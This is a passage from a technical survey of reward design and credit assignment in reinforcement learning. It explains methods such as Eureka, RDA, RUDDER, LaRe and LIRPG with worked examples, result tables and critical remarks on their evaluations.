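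The agent takes about 30,000 steps per second, far too many for a language model to judge. ONI therefore lets the game continue while a separate computer labels the most recent new messages. Over two billion steps, a small Llama model labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of what the agent saw. Zheng's group compared three ways of turning the labels into a reward:

- Retrieval stores each message with its label, "helpful" or "unhelpful". A helpful message earns 1, while an unhelpful or unlabelled one earns 0.
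- Classification trains a network on the same labels, so that it can also judge messages that the language model hasn't labelled.
- Ranking asks the language model to compare pairs, as Motif does, and fits a reward with many possible values.

Classification matched Motif on every task except finding the oracle, where it still did well. Retrieval was nearly as good, probably because NetHack repeats many messages early in the game. When Zheng's group kept only 1% of the labels, however, retrieval did much worse, while classification did about as well as before. Ranking did not do significantly better than classification, although only ranking can give a large pile of gold a higher reward than a few coins. All the tasks took place early in the game, so the agents saw only a small share of the possible messages.

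### Separate rewards for separate skills

A task with several parts is hard to describe with one reward model. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) therefore wrote descriptions of five NetHack skills, such as finding stairs down or trading with shopkeepers, and used Motif's method to make a reward for each. A language model then wrote code that sets when each skill may start and stop and selects the next one.

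The combined agent reached an area called the Gnomish Mines in 46% of games without any training on that task, compared with 9% for Motif agents trained for it. In one longer task, the agent had to visit three levels repeatedly, collect gold, defeat 25 monsters and then try to quit the game. It succeeded in 25% of games, while Motif never did. People still had to choose the skills and describe them, including when to use each one during training. When the agent practised each skill in separate episodes, it failed to learn most of them, because it needed the simpler skills to reach places where it could practise the harder ones.

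Later methods replace captions with camera images and use a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text. When the model is used only to judge success, the agent gets no reward until it is close to succeeding. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) therefore adds a second reward for following a generated example of the task. This reward guides the agent close enough to success for the model's judgments to be useful, and the model still determines whether the task is complete.

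### Eureka: writing the reward as a program

A reward program takes quantities such as the position of a robot's hand and returns a number. It runs quickly, and a person can read it. But as Zheng's group points out, the language model needs the environment's source code or a detailed description of its variables to write one, and it is unclear how such programs could handle images or free text.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) was the best-known early system of this kind. It gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's code, but no existing reward. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs, and the system trained a policy on each, then scored the policies with the environment's own measure of task success. GPT-4 then received the best program, its score and a record of how each part of the reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 new versions. With five rounds per search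 and five searches per task, GPT-4 generated 400 programs for each task.

Eureka's rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, even though the learning settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards. Without the record of the reward's parts, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. The comparison with experts covers the quality of the final reward but not the resources used to find it. According to *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, such a search can use more experience than the final training run.

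In one experiment, the numerical score did not match people's preferences. People described in words how a simulated humanoid should change its running, and GPT-4 used their descriptions to write a new reward. The humanoid then ran slightly slower, but most of the 20 people who compared the videos preferred its new gait to the one Eureka had found by maximising the score.

### Judging the policy by watching it

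Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this weakness by adding video to the search. Their system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to write the rewards and to examine what the trained policies do:

1. GPT-5 receives a written instruction, the simulator's code and an image, and divides the task into subtasks.
2. It writes several reward programs, four for a tabletop task and eight for a humanoid task. Each is a weighted sum of parts that correspond to the subtasks, with a large reward for success.
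3. The system trains a policy on each program and records three attempts by each policy.
4. GPT-5 looks at images from each attempt, along with the values of the reward's parts. It gives every subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and describes what went wrong.
5. The system keeps the program with the highest average score. GPT-5 may rewrite one subtask, and then revises the program to correct the failures it has described.

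The process runs for five rounds. To save computation, a new policy can start from the best policy of the previous round.

In one task, a humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. In an early round, the humanoid pushed the package by leaning its torso against it. GPT-5 gave the hand-contact subtask a score of 0.5 and noted that the reward for moving the package outweighed the reward for using the hands. It rewrote the subtask to require both palms on the package, then multiplied the reward for pushing by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the left hand scored 0.8 and the right hand 0, the multiplier would be 0, so pushing with one hand would earn nothing.

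By the second round, the humanoid delivered the package every time. Its alignment score, which measures how closely the behaviour follows the instruction, rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the five rounds. Eureka's score was 0.28. Its policy threw the package to the target, and Eureka could not distinguish a throw from a push because it used only numbers.

### Results on 16 tasks

Lee's group tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four humanoid tasks. They gave Eureka the same language model and computing budget. "Success" is the average success rate, as measured by the simulator's own test.

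| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Detailed reward written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

(The figures come from the paper's chart. Its text gives 0.25 and 0.08 for the detailed human reward on the humanoid tasks.)

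RDA and Eureka performed similarly on the tabletop tasks, although only RDA learned to plug in a charger. On the humanoid tasks, RDA followed the instructions more closely but succeeded less often than Eureka. A throw can satisfy the simulator's test, so some of Eureka's extra successes may be of the kind that RDA is designed to prevent. RDA also had trouble when subtasks conflicted. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it.

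To find out which part of RDA mattered most, Lee's group added its parts to Eureka one at a time and tested each version on the charger and package tasks. Starting each round from the best earlier policy raised average alignment only from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the visual analysis raised it to 0.82. Dividing the task into subtasks then made little difference to alignment, but raised success from 0.83 to 1.

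### A judge of the same kind

The alignment scores call for caution because they come from GPT-4.1, a vision-language model from the same company as GPT-5. GPT-4.1 rated videos of each policy from 1 to 5 on how well they matched the instruction. Lee's group chose a different model from the one inside RDA to reduce bias, but the two may still make similar mistakes. The test also measures something close to what RDA optimises, because RDA keeps whichever program GPT-5 scores highest on images of the behaviour. Eureka's search uses no such scores. If both models miss the same fault, RDA can select policies with that fault and the test will still score them highly. Human ratings, like those in Eureka's running experiment, would have been a more independent check.

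The scores also don't match the scale that Lee and colleagues describe. They write that they divided each rating by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, but their chart includes 0.16 and 0.07. They must have used a different conversion, at least for the chart. The comparison between methods still holds if they converted all the ratings in the same way.

The success rates support RDA's advantage on the charger task, and they don't depend on a language model's evaluation. The thrown package is also visible on video. The size of the alignment gap is less certain, especially with only four humanoid tasks and three training runs per task.

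### What the search costs and what it can miss

More candidate programs lead to better results. On the charger and package tasks, the average success rate rose from 0.20 with one program per round to 1 with eight. But each program requires training another policy, and a full search took 20 to 40 GPU hours for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid one.

The 2026 review describes several ways to reduce this computation. ORSO spends less training on programs that do badly early on. LaRes recalculates the rewards of old steps under each new program, so that new policies can learn from experience the system has already collected.

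Neither Eureka nor RDA guarantees policy invariance. One of GPT-5's first programs for the charger task gives up to 6.8 per step for holding the charger in line with the socket, and another 8 for success. If the episode ended at success, plugging the charger in would give at most 14.8 on that step. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Lee's group used, holding it just outside the socket forever could give a discounted total of up to 6.8/0.05 = 136. If the episode continued after success, the agent would get more reward by plugging it in. Whether the program is sound therefore depends on when the episode ends, which is set outside the program, and RDA relies on training the policy and watching it to find out.

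Potential-based shaping can provide that guarantee. According to the review, PRM4RL combines it with a progress measure that a language model helps write.

### Whether the agent designs the reward

In expert-driven design, as Devidze and colleagues define it, the designer already knows how to solve the task, which the language models in these experiments did not. In the *MaestroMotif* experiments, Llama reached the Gnomish Mines in 0.1% of games when it chose NetHack moves directly, but an agent trained on Llama's preferences reached them in 46%. Llama's knowledge, like h-DQN's list of objects, was useful but not enough to solve the task by itself.

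In these systems, one model writes the reward or makes the judgements behind it, and a separate policy learns from it. By contrast, a language model that learns from its own judgements does both. Whether the reward counts as self-generated depends on how closely the model and the policy are connected. Motif's reward is finished before the new agent starts training and comes from other agents' games, so it is closer to a reward designed by an outside adviser. ONI builds its reward during training from the agent's own experience, so it fits the definition well.

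RDA falls between them. The reward stays fixed while a policy trains, then changes in response to what that policy did. When the next policy starts from the best earlier one, the five rounds resemble one long training run with four changes of reward. The agent that designs its own reward is then the whole system of language model, simulator and policy. A person still supplies the instruction and the simulator's test of success, and the policy affects the design only through the records of behaviour and reward that GPT-5 examines.

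## Dividing a late reward among earlier steps: RUDDER

Most of the methods so far help an agent find a reward, whereas RUDDER (Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards) helps an agent that has already received one work out which earlier actions earned it. It changes when the agent receives reward within an episode but keeps the episode's total reward the same. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) first shows that a long delay harms the two standard ways of estimating an action's value.

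### Why a delay slows learning

Q-learning is a temporal-difference (TD) method, meaning that it updates each estimate using the estimate for the next step. If the next step's estimate is wrong, the updated one will be wrong too, an error that statisticians call bias. In the six-cell corridor, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, the start cell's true value is 1, but its estimate stays at zero until the fifth straight walk and then rises to only 0.1⁵, or 0.00001.

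Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this first correction shrinks exponentially with the delay, and conclude that TD methods need exponentially many updates. That overestimates the updates needed in a straight corridor, where later walks make much larger corrections and the start cell's estimate reaches 0.57 after 50 walks. Learning is slower when the agent takes a different route each time, because each walk passes information back only through the states it visits. Some TD methods pass a reward back many steps at once, but weaken it at each step. If each step keeps 90%, less than 0.003% of the reward is left after 100 steps.

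Monte Carlo methods wait until the episode ends and average the returns that followed each action. These estimates are unbiased, but each return includes the effects of everything else that happened. Suppose unrelated later events change the return by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. To estimate an action's average return with a standard error of 0.5, the agent needs (10/0.5)² = 400 episodes that include the action. The randomness of a late reward affects the estimates for every earlier state that can lead to it, and the number of such states can grow exponentially with the delay.

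### Rewarding changes in a prediction

RUDDER trains a second network, alongside the policy, to predict an episode's return from what the agent has seen and done so far. The network is an LSTM, which reads the steps in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. It trains only on stretches of play whose results are known, so its task is ordinary pattern recognition.

Let g₀, g₁, …, g_T be the predictions after each step, and let R be the actual return. The first step earns g₀, and each later step earns the change in the prediction, g_t − g_{t−1}. A final correction of R − g_T makes up for any error in the last prediction. The sum is

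g₀ + (g₁ − g₀) + … + (g_T − g_{T−1}) + (R − g_T) = R.

Each prediction is added once and subtracted once, so the total is R however bad the predictions are. Each policy therefore has the same average return as before, and the best policies don't change. Potential-based shaping relies on a similar cancellation, but its potential usually depends only on the current state, while RUDDER's prediction depends on the whole episode so far.

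The argument holds only if the agent does not discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, if the prediction mistakenly rose by 0.5 and then fell by 0.5 ten steps later, the agent would have a net gain of 0.33. It could then prefer actions that make the network's prediction too high for a while.

### A key, a door and two routes

Suppose an agent enters a room, takes a key or leaves it, and walks to a locked door by a fast or a slow route. It receives a reward of 1 if it opens the door before time runs out. At this stage of training, it takes the key in half of its episodes and the fast route in half. With the key, the fast route always succeeds and the slow route succeeds 60% of the time. The chance of success is therefore 0.4 when the agent enters the room, 0.8 once it has the key, and 0 if it leaves the key behind.

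The table shows three episodes on the slow route, assuming that the network predicts correctly. Each entry gives the redistributed reward, followed by the network's new prediction in brackets. At the end of each episode, the bracketed number is the actual return.

| Step | With key, in time | With key, too late | Without key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the room | 0.4 (0.4) | 0.4 (0.4) | 0.4 (0.4) |
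| Takes or leaves the key | 0.4 (0.8) | 0.4 (0.8) | −0.4 (0) |
| Takes the slow route | −0.2 (0.6) | −0.2 (0.6) | 0 (0) |
| Episode ends | 0.4 (1) | −0.6 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Taking the key gives a reward of 0.4 even in the episode that fails, because the failure came later. Under the original reward, an agent that took the key would receive 1 in 80% of episodes and 0 in the rest, and would have to average many episodes to estimate the value of taking it. Under the redistributed reward, taking the key always gives 0.4 and leaving it always gives −0.4. The gap of 0.8 is the true difference in value between the two actions.

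In this ideal case, the expected future reward is zero after every step. A correct prediction already averages over everything that can follow, so its later changes average to zero. After taking the key, the agent is equally likely to lose 0.2 on the slow route or gain 0.2 on the fast one. On the slow route, it then gains 0.4 in 60% of cases and loses 0.6 in 40%, which also averages to zero. The agent can therefore estimate an action's value by averaging the immediate rewards for it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this average equals the original value minus an amount that depends only on the state, so the actions in each state keep their ranking.

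The predictions are correct only for the current policy. If the agent learns to take the key in 90% of episodes, the prediction on entering the room rises to 0.72. Taking the key then gives a reward of only 0.08, while leaving it behind gives −0.72. The difference is still 0.8, but the network has to keep learning as the agent improves.

### Making the network remember the key

A network can predict the return well and still credit the wrong step. If the screen shows a key in the agent's inventory until the end of the episode, the network can base its prediction on the last screen rather than on the moment when the agent took the key. Most of the reward then stays at the end. Arjona-Medina's group call this the explaining-away problem.

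RUDDER addresses this by giving the network the differences between successive states. The key then appears in the input only when the agent picks it up, so the network must store that event to predict the return. In the Atari games, the network also sees the current frame, which makes this approach less effective. RUDDER therefore adds training targets that push the network to predict the return as early as possible.

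If the network's prediction for a stretch of play misses the actual return by 20% or more of the largest possible error, the agent learns from the original reward alone. For smaller errors, it learns from a mixture of the original and redistributed rewards, with more weight on the redistributed reward as the prediction improves.

### Three small tasks

Arjona-Medina's group first tested RUDDER on three tasks small enough to store the values in a table. In one, the agent was rewarded at the end for walking up to a bomb and defusing it, but received a small penalty for each step towards it. In another, only the first choice mattered, and later random events hid its effect. RUDDER learned significantly faster than the TD and Monte Carlo methods in both.

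In the third task, only the agent's first two moves mattered. Moving up and then right gave an immediate reward of −50 and a reward of 150 at the end, while any other start gave an immediate reward of 50. RUDDER needed about 1,000 episodes to learn this with a delay of 6 steps, and about the same with a delay of 20. Q(λ), a version of Q-learning that passes rewards back several steps at once, needed about 14,700 episodes with the shorter delay and 186,900 with the longer one. The best of the shaping methods tested at both delays needed about 4,000 episodes with the shorter delay and 35,900 with the longer one.

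RUDDER's speed advantage over the other methods here appears large in the results of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, but smaller than the exponential advantage they describe. When the delay grew about 3.3-fold, Q(λ)'s learning time grew about 13-fold, which is closer to quadratic growth than to exponential growth.

### Scores in 52 Atari games

For the Atari tests, Arjona-Medina's group added RUDDER to PPO, using settings they had tuned for PPO alone. They trained each version three times for 200 million frames per game. They singled out the first four games in the table because their rewards are delayed, and the rest show the range of results on other games.

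| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56 | 192 |
| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |
| Phoenix | 46,758 | 190,123 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 |
| Q\*bert | 28,763 | 16,631 |
| H.E.R.O. | 32,383 | 15,068 |
| Gopher | 102,916 | 23,367 |

The game Bowling gives points only at the end of a turn, more than 200 frames after the first throw. RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. In Venture, where the player scores by collecting treasure, RUDDER rewarded the agent for entering a room with treasure and then for getting closer to the treasure.

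In these now dated results, RUDDER had the higher final score in 29 of the 52 games and plain PPO in the other 23, so RUDDER's benefit was concentrated in certain games. When rewards come quickly, training a second network takes time and helps little.

To save time, the Atari version of RUDDER also split games into stretches of about 500 steps and used PPO's value estimate for the rewards after each stretch. For delays longer than a stretch, it therefore still depended on the kind of estimate it was meant to replace.

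### When the prediction is wrong or success never comes

Keeping the total reward unchanged preserves which policy is best, but it doesn't ensure that the agent finds that policy. Suppose the prediction wrongly rises by 0.3 whenever the agent passes a lamp, and the final correction subtracts 0.3. The total is still right, but an agent that averages only immediate rewards will learn to walk past the lamp. An agent that also counts later rewards can learn about the subtraction, but it then faces a delayed reward again. Arjona-Medina and colleagues offer versions of RUDDER that estimate the remaining future reward and correct for it. They also acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that training the network and the policy together will lead to an optimal policy.

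"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" attributes most of the method's failures in Atari games to the LSTM. In H.E.R.O., the LSTM produced false rewards like the one for the lamp. In Q\*bert, it overfitted to the first levels, and in Double Dunk it had the explaining-away problem.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the problem was exploration. If every episode has a return of zero, a network that always predicts zero makes no errors, and every redistributed reward is zero. RUDDER therefore doesn't train or use its network until stretches of play have produced different returns. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026), which reimplements RUDDER for comparison, keeps this condition and also waits for more than 256 episodes.

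*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) addresses the lack of successes by starting with a few demonstrations. These are too few to train an LSTM well, so the method replaces it with a technique biologists use to align related DNA or protein sequences. The program aligns the demonstrations, builds a profile of the events they share, and uses the profile to redistribute the reward. Someone who can supply demonstrations already knows how to solve the task, so Align-RUDDER is closer to expert-driven design than RUDDER is.

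### SECRET: taking credit to a new task

RUDDER learns its predictions for one task. In *Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Ferret, Marinier and colleagues propose that knowledge of which events earn rewards can be useful in other tasks. In their method, SECRET, a separate network processes a finished episode and predicts whether each reward was positive, negative or zero. The network uses attention, which weights each earlier step by how much the prediction draws on it. For example, if the prediction of the reward for opening a door puts 70% of the weight on the step where the agent took a key, that step gets most of the credit.

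SECRET then uses this credit to build a potential for shaping the reward in a new task. If states where the agent holds a key have a high potential, the agent receives a reward for taking a key in a maze it has never seen. A high attention weight doesn't prove that a step caused the reward, and keys may be useless in the new maze. But because the added reward is potential-based, misplaced credit can slow the agent's learning but can't change which policy is best.

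Both methods need an extra network that must first learn the task's rewards. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) calls this a significant complication of nearly all such methods.

### LaRe: a language model picks what to measure

RUDDER's network has to learn from returns alone which parts of a state matter. *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) uses a language model to narrow the search. In the paper's example, an agent must find a hidden button to open a door, and a light switch is closer by. Early in training, the agent often turns on the light before it happens to open the door. A network trained on these episodes may reward the agent for turning on the light, and the agent may then get stuck doing that.

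Their method, LaRe, has three stages:

1. GPT-4o reads a description of the task and the meaning of each number in the state. It writes a short program that calculates a few factors, each measuring one aspect of how well the agent is doing.
2. GPT-4o writes five such programs and combines them into a better one. The system runs the result on sample states and returns any error messages to GPT-4o until the program works.
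3. A small network, the decoder, turns the factors into a reward for each step. It trains alongside the agent, using the returns of the agent's episodes.

If φ is the program that calculates the factors and *f* is the decoder, training minimises the average over episodes of

[R − Σ f(φ(s_t, a_t))]²,

where the sum runs over all steps. For example, if one factor is forward speed and every episode's return is twice the sum of its speeds, the decoder learns to give each step a reward of twice its speed. In Eureka, the language model writes the whole reward, including how the parts combine. LaRe learns that from experience and did better than a version in which GPT-4o wrote the full reward.

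GPT-4o wrote a program with six factors for a simulated humanoid that has to stand up, including the height of the torso, the speed of the joints and the force used. Testing the program on sample states shows that it runs, but not that the factors measure what their names suggest. The factor for keeping the torso upright adds up absolute values, so it can give the same score to an upright torso and an upside-down one. The decoder can give such a factor little weight if it doesn't help to predict the return.

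Unlike RUDDER, LaRe has no final correction, so its step rewards match the return only as well as the decoder has learned to fit it, and the best policy may change. RUDDER also moves reward to earlier steps, which LaRe doesn't necessarily do. In the key-and-door task, a reward of 1 for opening the door and 0 for everything else fits the returns perfectly but leaves the delay as long as before.

### Results with and without the true reward

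Qu's group tested LaRe on four simulated robot tasks and six tasks with several agents. These environments normally give a reward at every step. The group hid those rewards and gave only their sum at the end of the episode, so they could compare LaRe's step rewards with the true ones. The table shows how many numbers describe a state, how many factors GPT-4o's programs calculated on average, and how strongly each set correlated with the true reward.

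| Task | Numbers in the state | Factors | Correlation, state | Correlation, factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid standing up | 376 | 5.6 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Two-legged "cheetah" running | 17 | 4.8 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Six agents covering landmarks | 26 | 5.6 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Six-agent predator and prey | 28 | 5.4 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

Without the check in the second stage, none of the programs for the landmark task ran, and at most 40% of those for the other three tasks did.

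The competing methods also divide the return among the steps, but they use the full state. As *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes them, one fits step rewards to the return directly, another gives every step an equal share, and a third fits only a random sample of the steps to save computation. LaRe learned faster than all of them and reached higher returns. In the cheetah task, its step rewards differed from the true ones by 0.7 on average, compared with 9.6 for the direct fit.

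LaRe's agents did about as well as agents trained on the true step rewards, and in some tasks better. Qu's group explain the better result for the humanoid by pointing out that the true reward measures height and control effort, while GPT-4o's factors also include stability, which helps the humanoid stay on its feet. This is plausible, but the evidence consists of learning curves over five runs, and the decoder uses the stability factors only as far as they help it match the returns.

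The longer 2024 version of *Latent Reward* adds tests on other tasks. GPT-4o's training text might have included good rewards for the standard tasks, so Qu's group invented a new task, in which three agents spread out to form the largest possible triangle without hitting obstacles. Agents trained with LaRe again did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. On one map of the strategy game StarCraft, LaRe beat the other methods but not the true reward. Qu's group attributed the shortfall to the map's mix of units, which all had to share a single reward.

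They also tried a truly sparse reward, which the cheetah received only if it finished more than a set distance from the start. The cheetah still went further with LaRe than with the competing methods, even though such a reward doesn't fit LaRe's assumption that the return is a sum of separate step rewards.

### Separating skill from luck

According to Bahrpeyma, delayed reward was still a central obstacle in 2026, and several papers from that year try to base credit on causes instead of predictions. A prediction can rise for reasons unrelated to the agent. If someone else happens to unlock the door, the network's prediction jumps to 1, and RUDDER rewards whatever action the agent was taking at that moment. With correct predictions, every action in that state would earn the same extra amount, so their ranking would not change, but the agent would still need more episodes to learn that the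 extra reward doesn't depend on its action.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) instead bases credit on how the return would have changed if the agent had acted differently. The method builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result according to what each participant adds. An action taken while someone else unlocks the door gets no credit, because any other action would have led to the same return. The paper shows that this division also preserves the optimal policy, and reports strong results on several tests of credit assignment.

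*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) uses a graph of causes to assign reward, because ordinary discounting favours recent actions whether or not they mattered. For example, the reward for a treasure goes back to opening the door, and from there to taking the key, however many steps lie between them. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's condition of zero expected future reward to segments of a language model's written reasoning. Estimating each segment's value by generating many continuations would be too slow for training, unless the segments were so long that they gave only coarse credit.

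## Learning the reward by its effect on the task: from the optimal reward problem to LIRPG

RUDDER and LaRe fit their rewards to the returns of past episodes, and neither method checks whether those rewards help the agent learn the task better. In another line of work, a reward counts as good if an agent that learns from it ends up collecting more task reward, whatever form the reward takes.

### The optimal reward problem

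Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a search. The designer has an agent, a collection of environments, a set of candidate rewards, and a measure F of how well an agent's whole life went. For each candidate *r*, a fresh agent spends a lifetime in an environment E, learning from *r* alone, which produces a history h(r, E). The optimal reward is

r\* = the candidate *r* with the highest average F(h(r, E)) over the environments.

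The designer cares only about F, which the agent never sees. If F's own reward is among the candidates, the optimal reward can't do worse than it, so the question is when another reward does better.

In one of their experiments, an agent lived in a grid of 36 cells with food in one corner and water in another. Each step on which it wasn't hungry added 1 to F, and a meal removed hunger for a single step. Drinking added nothing to F directly, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty. After a drink, thirst came back with a probability of 0.1 per step.

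Singh's group tried 3,240 rewards, each giving one number to every combination of hunger and thirst, on Q-learning agents that lived for 75,000 steps. The best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalized thirst, and the best penalty was 0.04. When the reward for not being thirsty was too high, the agent drank a lot and ate too rarely.

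With unlimited time, a Q-learning agent would have learned from hunger alone that it needed water. With the penalty, each new agent did not have to learn this. The locations of food and water changed between lifetimes, so an agent still had to learn them, but the need for water never changed and could be built into the reward.

In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to find food, but the boxes were empty for the first half of its life. The best of about 54,000 rewards encouraged the agent to open them anyway, so it was well practised by the time food appeared. This behaviour might have looked like curiosity, although nobody had written a curiosity bonus into the reward.

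### A bird that can't see the worm

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) proposed a general explanation for why a different reward helps: real agents are limited, and the best reward depends on how they are limited.

In their test environment, a bird hunts for worms in a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. There is one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten. The alternative adds a recency bonus. If the bird last took an action in its current state *c* steps ago, taking it again earns 1 − 1/c, which is 0 after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.99 after a hundred. The search chose the weights of the two parts.

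In the first experiment, the bird could see the worm but planned only a few steps ahead. If the worm was further away than that, every move looked equally good and the bird moved at random. The recency bonus sent it down corridors it hadn't visited lately, which in some cases helped as much as planning two steps further. The bonus made no difference to a bird that planned eight steps ahead, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, or to one that didn't plan at all.

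In the second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but saw the worm only when standing on it. It also kept no record of which corridors it had just checked. The table converts the results to worms per 1,000 steps.

| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Learns from the designer's reward | 0.0086 |
| Learns from the best reward found | 74.5 |
| Keeps track of where the worm could be | 115.3 |

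With the designer's own reward, the bird ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, far fewer than by moving at random. This is probably because its model treats worms as appearing in a given place with a certain frequency. The bird therefore keeps returning to where it once found one, although the next worm is always somewhere else. In the best reward, the weight on recency was 0.989 and that on eating only 0.147.

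This result complicates the case for policy invariance. The recency bonus isn't potential-based and never fades, so nothing guarantees that the best policy under it is best for eating worms. But the bird can't carry out the best policy for eating worms, because that requires a memory it doesn't have. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a different reward.

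They also checked whether a reward designed for one environment works in another. In one grid, the bird couldn't tell two cells of a dark room apart, and in another, a fan blew it away from the worm. In both grids, the bird's model was wrong about one area, and the best rewards penalised it for going where its predictions were poor. In the windy grid, the reward tuned for the dark room gave 78 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 81 for the reward tuned for that grid and 34 for the designer's reward.

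### Adjusting the reward during the agent's life

These searches simulated many complete lifetimes for every candidate reward. Later in 2010, Sorg, Singh and Lewis's *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* replaced them with Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), a method that improves the reward during the agent's one lifetime.

The agent scores each action by planning a few steps ahead with its model and adding up the designed rewards it expects. It then picks an action at random, favouring those with higher scores. A small change in the reward's parameters η changes the scores and therefore the action probabilities, so η can be treated as parameters of the policy.

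The calculation runs alongside the planning. Suppose η is the weight on recency, and a planned two-step route has recency values of 0.5 and 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.95, raising η by 0.01 raises the route's score by 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.95 × 0.9), or about 0.014. If the alternatives gain less, the bird becomes more likely to take this route.

At every step, the program records which changes to η would have made the chosen action more likely, and it keeps a fading sum *z* of these records. It then updates the reward with

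η ← η + α × (task reward just received) × z,

where α is the learning rate. When the bird eats a worm, the parameters shift so as to make its recent choices more likely. Sorg and colleagues proved that for a fixed model, and under some technical conditions, this process settles down, typically at a local optimum.

They tested it on the corridors, where six steps of planning were now enough to see any worm. Birds that planned three to five steps ahead and adjusted their recency weights reached the best possible result within 5,000 steps. Birds with a separate reward parameter for every action in every situation approached the same result at all planning depths, though more slowly at intermediate depths.

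In another test, the bird's model left out the walls between the corridors. The birds still reached the best result at every depth tested, because a flexible enough reward can cancel out a bad model's errors. But learning took more than ten times as long, and the bird that ignored the model learned fastest.

### LIRPG: a gradient through the agent's own learning step

PGRD is for agents that plan with a model. Many agents have no model and learn a policy directly, so the reward affects what they do only by changing what they learn. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) introduced LIRPG, a method for tracing this indirect effect, in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*.

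The agent has a policy with parameters θ and an intrinsic reward r_η(s, a) with parameters η, both usually neural networks. It learns by policy gradient: after each episode, the program makes every action the agent took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed it. LIRPG adds a second update, for the reward:

1. **Policy step.** The program changes the policy using the sum of the task reward and λ times the intrinsic reward. If G is the discounted sum of these from the current step onwards, and π_θ(a|s) is the probability of the action taken, then θ′ = θ + α × G × ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s).
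2. **Task return of the changed policy.** With G^ex as the return from task reward alone, the program estimates how the task return J would respond to a further change in θ′: ∇_θ′ J ≈ G^ex × ∇_θ′ π_θ′(a|s) / π_θ(a|s).
3. **Influence of the reward on the policy.** The old θ and the task reward don't depend on η, so only the intrinsic part of step 1 matters: ∇_η θ′ = αλ × [∇_η r_η now + γ∇_η r_η one step later + γ²∇_η r_η two steps later + …] × ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s).
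4. **Reward step.** By the chain rule, the effect of η on the task return is the product of the two: η′ = η + β × ∇_θ′ J × ∇_η θ′.

This product is called a meta-gradient. Dividing by π_θ in step 2 lets the program reuse the episode it already has instead of collecting a new one from the changed policy for every update.

For example, suppose an agent makes a single choice between left and right. Right earns a task reward of 1 and left earns 0. The agent goes right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 at θ = 0, and the intrinsic rewards for both actions start at 0. Let α = 0.4 and λ = β = 1.

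The agent goes right and gets a return of 1. The gradient of the log probability is 0.5, so θ′ = 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the probability of going right rises to 0.55. Step 2 gives 0.55 × 0.45/0.5, or about 0.495. In step 3, each unit of intrinsic reward for going right would have raised θ′ by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Multiplying the results of steps 2 and 3 gives about 0.1, so going right now earns an intrinsic reward of 0.1 on top of its task reward, and the policy will shift a little faster next time. If the agent had gone left, the task return in step 2 would have been 0 and neither intrinsic reward would have changed.

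In a longer episode, the sum in step 3 includes all later time steps, so one task reward near the end can change the intrinsic reward of many earlier actions.

### Fifteen games and five simulated robots

Zheng and colleagues added LIRPG to A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and trained it five times on each of 15 Atari games for 50 million steps. It scored higher than A2C alone in all 15 games, and in nine of them the margin was more than 10% on a scale based on human scores. They also compared it with an agent that received a bonus of 0.01 for every step it stayed alive. LIRPG did better in every game except Space Invaders and Asterix.

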